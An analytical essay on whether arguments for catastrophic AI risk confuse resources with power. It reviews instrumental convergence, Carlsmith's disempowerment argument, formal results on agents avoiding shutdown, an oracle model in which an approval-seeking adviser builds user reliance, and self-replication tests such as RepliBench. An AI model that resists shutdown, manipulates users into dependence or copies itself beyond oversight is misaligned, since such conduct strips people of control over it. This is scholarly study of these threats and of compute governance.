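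All these tests may also underrate resources. Biddle points out that states may compare their forces in peacetime, agree on who would win, and settle the dispute without fighting. The wars that happen would then be the unusual cases in which the balance was unclear or one side misjudged it. If a small state gives up a border province because its neighbour has twenty times as many soldiers, the neighbour's army has decided the outcome, but the case would not appear in a list of wars. Judging military power only by wars has the same weakness as Dahl's study of New Haven.

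Biddle tried to avoid this problem by simulating variations of a real battle. Researchers had recorded the minute-by-minute movements of the vehicles and infantry teams at 73 Easting, a tank battle of the 1991 Gulf War, and entered them into a Defense Department simulation called Janus. Biddle reran the battle seven times, changing the technology or the way the troops fought while keeping everything else the same. The results supported his theory and contradicted theories based on equipment alone. Their accuracy depends on the simulation's assumptions about how tanks and soldiers behave, but a simulation can test what an army could have done as well as what it did.

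## Do arguments for catastrophic AI risk mistake resources for power?

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to gather money, energy and computers because these resources are useful for almost any goal. They worry that such a system could end up in control of humanity. A reader of Lukes may suspect them of the vehicle fallacy, since an AI system could have more resources than anyone else and still be unable to get its way.

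In outline, the argument is:

1. More resources would help an agent to achieve almost any *final goal*, meaning a goal it values for its own sake.
2. A capable AI system would therefore acquire a great many resources, whatever its final goal was.
3. It would then have power over humanity.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2 without a *conversion premise*, that this particular agent could use these resources to get its way while people tried to stop it. Suppose an AI system controls a billion dollars and a building full of processors. A court can freeze the money, and the electricity company can cut off the building. To show that the system has power over the court or the company, someone has to explain how it would prevent this, perhaps by running copies of itself elsewhere before anyone noticed.

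Someone commits the vehicle fallacy if they omit the conversion premise because they equate resources with power. Stating and defending the premise avoids the fallacy, even if the premise turns out to be false.

Some versions of the argument hardly need the conversion premise. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts a speculation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build computers to search for a proof. A machine that could take the Earth from eight billion unwilling people would already have power over them, so its power would explain its resources and not the other way round. The conversion premise matters most in stories where a system starts out weak, earns its resources by trade, and becomes dangerous because of what it has accumulated.

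### Resources as means

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would have "basic drives", such as drives to preserve itself, keep its current goals and amass resources. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes these drives as tending to increase an agent's "general influence and freedom of action". On this description, resources contribute to influence but are not the same thing as influence.

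In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned Omohundro's idea into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes Bostrom's claim that some instrumental values would make an agent more likely to realize its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. This treats resources as a means to a goal. It doesn't confuse the two, just as saying that scholarships help students graduate doesn't confuse a scholarship with a degree. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that the concept of power plays little explicit role in either Omohundro's paper or Bostrom's. Neither of them commits the vehicle fallacy, but their thesis leaves open whether an AI system could overcome human resistance.

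Thorstad objects to an earlier step, where an argument can fail even if it avoids the vehicle fallacy. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Showing that something would help many agents therefore does not show that they would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

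*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is mainly about power, not resources. Its argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with certain advanced abilities, and there will be strong incentives to build them. Building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do seek it but still look attractive to deploy. Some deployed systems will then seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered, and that will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith first put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

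His wording sometimes makes power sound like a possession. He expects suitably intelligent agents to have incentives to "gain and maintain various types of power", and in a passage that Tarsney quotes, he says that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". If "power" means whatever is useful for accomplishing objectives, then money and processors are power, as riches were for Hobbes, but if it means the ability to accomplish them, money is only a means to power. An AI system could have a great deal of power in the first sense without being able to disempower anyone.

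The argument survives this ambiguity because Carlsmith states the conversion premise. His first premise requires systems that outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring significant power today, such as military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion. An owner of money or hardware needs these skills to turn it into outcomes. His fifth premise is that the systems' search for power would succeed on the scale of the whole species. He treats this as a separate premise with its own probability, which he would not need to do if he equated resources with power.

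### Is superior skill enough?

A critic could reply that this only moves the fallacy from resources to intelligence. An AI system's intelligence is more like a swimmer's muscles than a fortune, but having intelligence is not the same as being able to get its way against opposition.

Carlsmith himself provides some of the evidence for this reply. People often argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so we should be careful about building anything more intelligent than we are. He calls this argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that a single human with no education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, and that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology.

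He also avoids making the link between intelligence and power true by definition. He uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He expressly excludes being better at achieving objectives, which leaves open whether a more intelligent system would achieve more.

In Morriss's terms, skill at planning and persuasion gives an AI system abilities, whereas the conversion premise is about its ableness, meaning what it could do in a world with particular police forces, power stations and rival AI systems. Superior skill makes the premise more plausible, because a good strategist finds uses for resources that a poor one would miss, but nobody can settle it without describing the opposition. Carlsmith can fairly say that he allows for this, since he treats human disempowerment as a further step that might not happen. Those who think his probability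 for that step is too high have an empirical disagreement with him rather than a disagreement about what power is.

### A model in which resources never hurt

Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to give Omohundro's claims a mathematical basis. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions, which determines what it can do in each one. Its actions can use up or produce resources. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the strategy with the highest total value.

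Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that resources are "never detrimental", because having more of them can only give an agent more freedom of action. This is true in their model because the agent can leave any resource unused, and nobody treats it differently for having it. Carla had at least as much power as Dan under much the same conditions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore built the link between resources and options into the model. The model could not represent Baldwin's example of nuclear weapons that are a handicap at the United Nations.

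Their main theorem concerns a region whose state does not matter to the agent. Suppose the region contains what they call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that replaces the resources it uses and produces extra ones, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than went into making them. If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The same holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the region matters less to it than the gain elsewhere.

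They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit gives the agent one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts as four 0s, and doesn't care about a neighbouring region of four bits where humans live. If it leaves the humans alone, it can burn two of its own bits and use the energy to change the other two, finishing with two 1s. If it burns all four of the humans' bits instead, it can change all four of its own bits to 1s.

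The humans in this example do nothing to stop the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can handle other agents only if the main agent can predict the results of acting in their regions, so any resistance has to be represented as resources the main agent uses up by acting there. If the humans could defend themselves well enough that the agent had to use one unit of energy to seize each bit, it would have nothing to gain by attacking.

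Benson-Tilsen and Soares state the conversion premise openly: they describe what a sufficiently powerful agent would do "assuming it could find some way to do it". They also predict that an agent would trade with humans for as long as it gained more from trade than from force, which they think is reasonable to expect unless the machine is much more powerful than the whole human race. So they start from an agent with superior power and ask which resources it would take. This reverses the inference from resources to power, and it isn't a fallacy.

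In one weaker passage, they argue that an AI system would very likely find Earth's resources worth the effort of taking. Each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly a hundred million joules in living matter, and humans have readily gained a surplus from the biosphere. But humans gained most of that surplus from plants, animals and soil, which cannot organize a defence. The energy figures measure how much an AI system would gain from the land, but not how hard it would be to take the land from people with armies.

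### A formula for power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and give a formula for it. They work with *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state. A *discount rate*, γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. A *reward function*, which assigns a reward to every state, represents a goal. The power that an agent has in state *s* is then:

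POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R* is a reward function drawn at random, *V*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy for *R* would earn from state *s*, and E means the average over random draws of *R*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step.

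Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A permanently shut-down agent stays in one state forever, and the reward for that state is 1/2 on average, so the agent's POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states will choose the one with the higher reward, which is 2/3 on average, so its POWER is 2/3. With three states to choose from, its POWER is 3/4.

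Turner and colleagues illustrate their definition with the saying "money is power". Taken literally, the saying is an example of the vehicle fallacy, but money does not appear in their formula for POWER. An agent's bank balance could be part of a state's description, but it would raise the agent's POWER only if it led to better futures.

The formula leaves out skill because *V* is what the best possible policy would earn. Turner and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery. In their more formal example, an agent first goes left or right. On the left, half of its possible actions lead to one ending and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third ending, one to a fourth, and an astronomically large number of others to a fifth. An agent exploring at random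 would almost certainly never find the two rare actions.

They therefore propose a second measure, which uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the best possible one. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, and the reward for each ending is a random number between 0 and 1, its power is as follows.

| What the agent knows | Power at the start | After going left | After going right |
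|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The original formula always gives the figures in the bottom row, so it ranks going right above going left. But going left gives more power to an agent that doesn't know about the rare actions. So three agents in the same position can differ in power because they differ in skill, just as three owners of the same bicycle can.

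The formula also gives a shut-down agent a score of 1/2, although it can do nothing. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that POWER partly measures luck, because it depends on how valuable the reachable outcomes happen to be as well as on the agent's ability to make a difference. Napel and Widgrén made a similar complaint about a voting index that counts satisfied voters as powerful. The problem is less serious for Turner and colleagues' theorems, which only compare one state with another.

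The theorems rest on a symmetry argument. Suppose one action leads to shutdown and another to a place where the agent can settle in either of two states. For any reward function that makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other states gives a reward function that makes the other action best. So at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the action with more options as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues conclude that, in many environments where shutdown is a dead end, optimal agents would avoid it under most reward functions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to many non-optimal ways of making decisions. The extension makes the tendency more believable in real systems, but it concerns which options an agent would choose, not whether more money or processors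 would give the agent more options.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, "extrapolating" from their results, that optimal policies will accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense disempowers other agents. Thorstad objects that they give no extended argument for the conjecture and that their results are mostly about avoiding shutdown. He says an agent that puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals might want to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

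Thorstad also shows how counting options can mislead. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which an agent does something harmless, like counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad uses this to argue that the danger would be easy to fix. If one replies that any sensible agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are about equally valuable, then counting states doesn't tell us much about shutdown either. An agent that could settle in the best of a thousand Dreamland states would have a POWER of 1000/1001, although it could not affect anything outside Dreamland.

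Turner and colleagues define power as an ability and call their claim about resources a conjecture, so they do not commit the vehicle fallacy. But their theorem does not show that AI systems would gather resources, or that doing so would give them control of humanity, although people cite it as proof of both.

### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney defines power for an agent working through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. He does not assume that the agent receives a reward at every step. Each strategy gives it a *lottery*, a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney defines "wider" precisely in four ways, and for each he asks what an agent would do if its goals were random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no set of goals ruled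 out.

| Relation | Position A gives more power than position B if... | Offered a choice, an agent with random goals is... |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others as well | more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's range, so A improves on B in every direction | almost certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | A's range includes a copy of B's with the outcomes relabelled, and other lotteries as well | at least as likely to choose A |
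| Permuted interiority | a relabelled copy of B's range lies strictly inside A's | more likely to choose A |

None of these definitions refers to resources. But Tarsney suggests that an agent might gain power in the sense of interiority by getting more of an all-purpose resource, such as money, energy or compute, if this made it better at pursuing *any* goal. He admits that this assumption involves "quite a bit of idealization".

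Interiority is very demanding. Extra money does not increase power in this sense if there is even one goal it does not help achieve, such as making a fair coin land heads tomorrow. It does not increase power in the sense of inclusion either if it makes even one goal harder to achieve. Tarsney accepts that real choices will rarely, if ever, satisfy either relation, because almost every option rules out something that another allows.

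He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a one in six chance of each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one terrible outcome should choose the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that only wants one particular outcome should choose the second, where its chance of getting it is a half instead of a third. If we can't tell which position gives more power without knowing the agent's goals, we can't tell by counting its resources either.

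The problem matters less for an agent that could achieve *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Almost any agent would find absolute or near-absolute power attractive, unless it had to give up a great deal to get it or its prospects were already excellent. Tarsney says that instrumental convergence will be more informative if we expect AI systems to have superhuman capabilities that give them "a good shot" at near-absolute power. If they live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything like that, instrumental convergence may be of little help in predicting what they will do. Because he treats the conversion premise as a condition that may or may not hold, he does not commit the vehicle fallacy.

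In a passage that Tarsney quotes, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow identifies where a less careful writer could commit the fallacy. He points out that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without cost, then it is a tautology that power is useful. But whether money and processors are useful for almost any end depends on the circumstances. A writer who concluded from the tautology that AI systems would hoard processors would have switched from power to its vehicle. The writer would switch from the vehicle back to power if they then inferred from the hoard that the systems could control us.

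Tarsney replies that his results are still worth having because they imply that an agent may accept a loss or run a risk to gain power. But this implication concerns power, not resources such as processors. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might leave an AI system with fewer options, because there would be fewer agents to interact with. For example, a system that wanted to win chess tournaments against people could not do so in a world without people, even if it owned every chessboard.

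### What would it mean to disempower humanity?

An agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the others would agree. Each therefore has absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney thinks one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of others' when agents want different things and will not give way. Anyone arguing for catastrophic AI risk has to show that this is our situation, and what exactly humans would lose.

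*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three kinds of disempowerment distinguished by Adam Bales. In *domination*, AI systems actively exercise power over humans. In *incapacitation*, AI systems undermine people's power to get things they want. In *disenfranchisement*, AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future.

Domination requires the full conversion premise, since an AI system can't dominate people unless it can overcome their resistance. Incapacitation may require much less. If AI systems bought most of a region's electricity, its hospitals might have to close even though no system could make a single resident do anything. Counting resources would provide good evidence in this case, because a hospital without electricity can't treat many patients, however skilled its staff are. Chin and colleagues point out more generally that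 humans can lose control without AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook.

People can be disenfranchised without any change in who owns what. If ministers followed an AI system's advice on every question, the system might determine a country's future even though the ministers still had the budget, the army and the legal authority.

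Thorstad reports that Bales thinks many of these forms of disempowerment could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. He adds that power as Turner and colleagues define it matches none of the three. Anyone who uses their theorem in an argument for catastrophe therefore has to say which kind of disempowerment would follow and why.

### An adviser that owns nothing

People also make the opposite mistake of inferring that an AI system is harmless because it has no resources. Some safety proposals rely on this inference and would "box" an AI by allowing it only to answer questions. Such a system, known as an *oracle*, has no money, machinery or legal rights, and its user is always free to ignore it.

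Oberman models what could happen when someone consults an oracle repeatedly. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Each message can change how much they rely on the oracle, according to the rule:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.01 and reliance never fades, someone who starts out ignoring the oracle will follow its advice 1% of the time after one message and 63% after a hundred. Oberman compares this to a driver who finds that an assistant's directions are usually right, stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

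This can happen even if the oracle does not want power. Oberman assumes that it maximizes the approval it gets from its user, and that users who already defer to it rate its answers more highly. In his numerical example, a message that builds reliance is slightly less helpful than the best answer, so the oracle immediately loses 0.1 units of approval by sending it. If the user was not already relying on the oracle, the message then adds 0.01 units in every later round, with each round counting for 5% less than the one before. Fourteen later rounds would add about 0.097 units in total, less than the initial loss, and fifteen would add about 0.102. The oracle therefore does best by building reliance in conversations of sixteen rounds but never in conversations of fifteen. With no limit on the conversation, it would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the user followed its advice about 47% of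 the time, and then stop.

Oberman measures a person's power by what they can guarantee whatever the oracle says, much as A's power in the auction example depended on what A could be sure of getting whatever the other bidders did. In his simplest case, a person chooses in each round between a difficult task they value and an easy one they don't, and the oracle can steer them towards the easy one. As the oracle's influence grows, the share of rounds in which they can guarantee doing the valued task falls from 100% to 1 − ε. They lose this guarantee even if the oracle only gives good advice, because Oberman counts the oracle's power whether or not the oracle uses it. An observer who looked only for bad advice would commit the exercise fallacy, and one who tried to list the oracle's possessions would find none at any stage.

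Dowding could reply that the oracle does have a resource, since his list of resources includes reputation, and Oberman himself calls growing influence the oracle's "analogue of resource acquisition". But the oracle cannot sell or transfer the user's habit of deferring to it. The habit belongs to the user, just as the bully's expectations in Dowding's example belong to the bully. And if we do count the habit as the oracle's resource, we can no longer argue that the oracle is harmless because it owns nothing.

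Oberman calls his rule for how reliance grows "deliberately a caricature". People in the model either obey the advice or ignore it, whereas a real driver might infer from an odd route that there is traffic ahead and take a third route. He also assumes, without showing, that reliance increases approval. The model therefore shows that a system can gain power over someone without acquiring any possessions, but not how often this happens.

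It also gives a reason to distrust a safety check that testers run only once, before anyone has used the system. The oracle may have no influence at that point, and each later message can pass the same check while reliance builds up. Oberman finds that a fixed cap on reliance, imposed from outside the conversation, would limit how much of the guarantee a person could lose. Resetting the relationship often enough, every fifteen rounds in his example, would remove the oracle's incentive to build reliance. Neither measure would undo the effects of advice the person had already followed.

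## Do counts of compute and wealth show what AI systems and people can do?

An AI adviser can gain influence without owning anything, so a list of its possessions is a poor guide to what it can do. Most published figures about AI instead measure a system's *compute*, which means either the processing capacity of the chips that run it or the total number of calculations used to train it. Compute is a resource, since its owner can rent it out, sell it or lose it, but it is more consistently linked to ability than oilfields or battalions are.

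### What a calculation buys

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its training compute grows, by about 11% for every tenfold increase. Developers can therefore train small models and use them to estimate how well a much larger one will predict text. Models that predict text better usually also program and translate better, but no equally simple formula relates prediction error to those abilities.

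The number of calculations in a training run is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of *tokens*, or words and pieces of words, that it reads. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that a model's performance depends heavily on the balance between the two. Gopher, an earlier model from their company, DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 5 × 10²³ calculations. This was too little text for a model of its size. Their new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10²³ calculations. With nearly the same compute, Chinchilla scored about seven percentage points higher on a broad exam-style test.

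Algorithms also improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer can match a two-year-old model's performance with an eighth of the compute. Chips differ in more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

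Staff used to be an input separate from compute, but AI systems now do some of the research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much this speeds up one leading developer. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure. If it is roughly right, a developer can now turn spare compute into something like extra researchers, which makes compute more fungible.

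### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce any large-scale risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations and includes later fine-tuning in the total. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so the California law uses both compute and money to decide which rules apply.

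Any compute threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A model with 100 billion parameters takes about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is under the European threshold. Training it on two trillion more tokens would put it over the threshold, although its users would probably not notice the difference.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made a more serious objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed compute thresholds will probably fail. Small new models often outperform much larger old ones. Developers can also improve a finished model without adding to its training compute, by letting it reason for longer or use tools.

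Comparisons of models by size need some care, because a smaller model may have been trained with more compute. BLOOM, a model from 2022, has 176 billion parameters but was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, which took about 4 × 10²³ calculations. The smallest Llama 3 model, from 2024, has 8 billion parameters but was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ calculations. If the Llama model does better, this counts against judging models by their size but not against judging them by compute.

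In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They argued that compute should not by itself decide what precautions a developer must take. Compute works as a first filter because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

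Under the European rule, compute is evidence of ability that other evidence can outweigh. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute behind it, and the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. California's law defines a frontier model by its compute and has no provision for rebuttal, although it mostly requires disclosure.

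If algorithms kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues found, a result that took 10²⁵ calculations when the AI Act came into force in August 2024 would take less than a tenth of that by the end of 2026, and a model that achieved it would escape the Act's presumption. But a regulator who gave up on compute would have to rely on tests of ability, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. I think this is a good reason to keep the thresholds as filters and revise them often, even though Hooker is right that they go out of date quickly.

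### Fourteen times the hardware

Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Cottier and Bye had to work this out from satellite pictures. They used the number and size of the cooling units on each roof to estimate how much heat a building can shed, and therefore how much power its computers can draw. They then used sales figures to infer which chips fill the racks. They estimate that there are about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. Their 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or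 roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the gap in compute would suggest. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months, and says the United States has about seven times as much compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the compute advantage at nine to one. The ratio is much smaller for the electrical capacity of all data centres, whether or not they are used for AI. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, give 56 gigawatts for the United States and just over 24 for China, and note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of fifteen.

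We can convert a compute ratio into a lag in months by calculating how long the leader's compute takes to grow by that ratio. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. At that pace, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would be about 17 months behind. But better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If that requirement halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. If both countries get these improvements at the same time, their effective compute grows about 11.6 times a year, and the same sevenfold gap is a lag of only about ten months.

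| What the count compares | Ratio | Lag from growth in compute alone | Lag if both sides share better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data-centre power, from Everlyn and colleagues | 2.3 | 7 months | 4 months |
| National AI compute, from Freedom Frequency | 7 | 17 months | 10 months |
| National AI compute, from Parrack | 9 | 19 months | 11 months |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, from Cottier and Bye | 14 | 22 months | 13 months |

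In the last column, the figure for national AI compute is ten or eleven months, fairly close to Wang's six to nine. The count of electrical power comes close in the column before it, but probably by luck, because it includes data centres unrelated to AI. A single site is the worst guide of the four. The calculation is rough, and Wang's lag is also an estimate. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire said Moonshot's Kimi K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model as of July 2026. Moonshot claimed that it was comparable to the best American models, which would mean almost no lag.

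The Horinger comparison does provide some evidence about the largest training run that each country could carry out in one place. Horinger is the smaller site, but it is still large. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives its peak speed as 1.6 × 10²⁰ calculations a second. If a single run could use the whole site at 30% of that speed, it would cross the European threshold in about two and a half days and the Californian one in about 24 days.

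The comparison leaves out the compute China has elsewhere. By August 2026 Horinger held only about 11% of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed it. Comparing chipmakers has a similar weakness. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, but Chinese developers do not have to rely on Huawei alone.

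The location of a data centre also doesn't show who benefits from it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, an earlier site, and Anthropic as its user. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. America's ninefold advantage is divided among rival companies, much as half the wealth of a town may belong to people who never agree.

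### Testing what models can do

METR's best-known measure is based on performance rather than inputs. Its researchers give models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and compare the results with how long skilled people need for each task. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original results showed horizons doubling every four months. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added much longer tasks, found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. If horizons double every four months, a lag of six to nine months means a horizon roughly a third to a fifth as long.

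A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a job that would take a person five hours, whether or not the model itself works for that long. The exact number is uncertain, partly because few people have worked through the longest tasks. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

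ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to account for this kind of uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

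Time horizons measure an ability. The evidence for an ability has to come from its exercise, but we can learn from many attempts at many tasks what a model can do if asked, including things nobody has yet asked it to do at work. It is harder to know how well this ability carries over to real workplaces. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

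The two sets of figures may both be right about different things, although Naam concludes that the charts are wrong. A test task usually comes with clear instructions and everything needed to finish it, whereas a real project depends on unwritten knowledge and other people's unfinished work. Morriss would say that METR measures ability and the companies measure ableness. Part of the gap may also come from a lack of ability. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of those evaluations useful.

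RepliBench, which Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help, which includes obtaining money and compute. They found that models could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled with the identity checks that financial firms require. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The researchers concluded that these models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves but were improving rapidly. METR puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about an hour, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

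RepliBench measures the ability to acquire resources. A model that passes the tests may have no money, but it has the power to get some, and someone who looked only at its account balance would miss this. One success in ten attempts would be unacceptable in a surgeon, but it may be enough here, because a model that can try again after nine rejected applications still ends up with a computer.

An older benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, scored power differently. Alexander Pan and colleagues (2023) had AI agents play 134 text adventures by repeatedly choosing a character's next action. A language model had labelled the scenes for things such as money and influence over other characters. The researchers added up the labels along each agent's path and compared the total with that of an agent choosing at random. Agents trained to win points tended to act more ruthlessly, although the researchers could steer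 them towards less harmful choices.

The benchmark was useful for studying how agents behave, but its power score mixes what characters hold with how they use their power. A character who could take the throne but declines has the same power at that moment as one who accepts, yet only the one who accepts goes on to the scenes that would raise the score.

*Empowerment* is a more general measure, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about its later states:

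Empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

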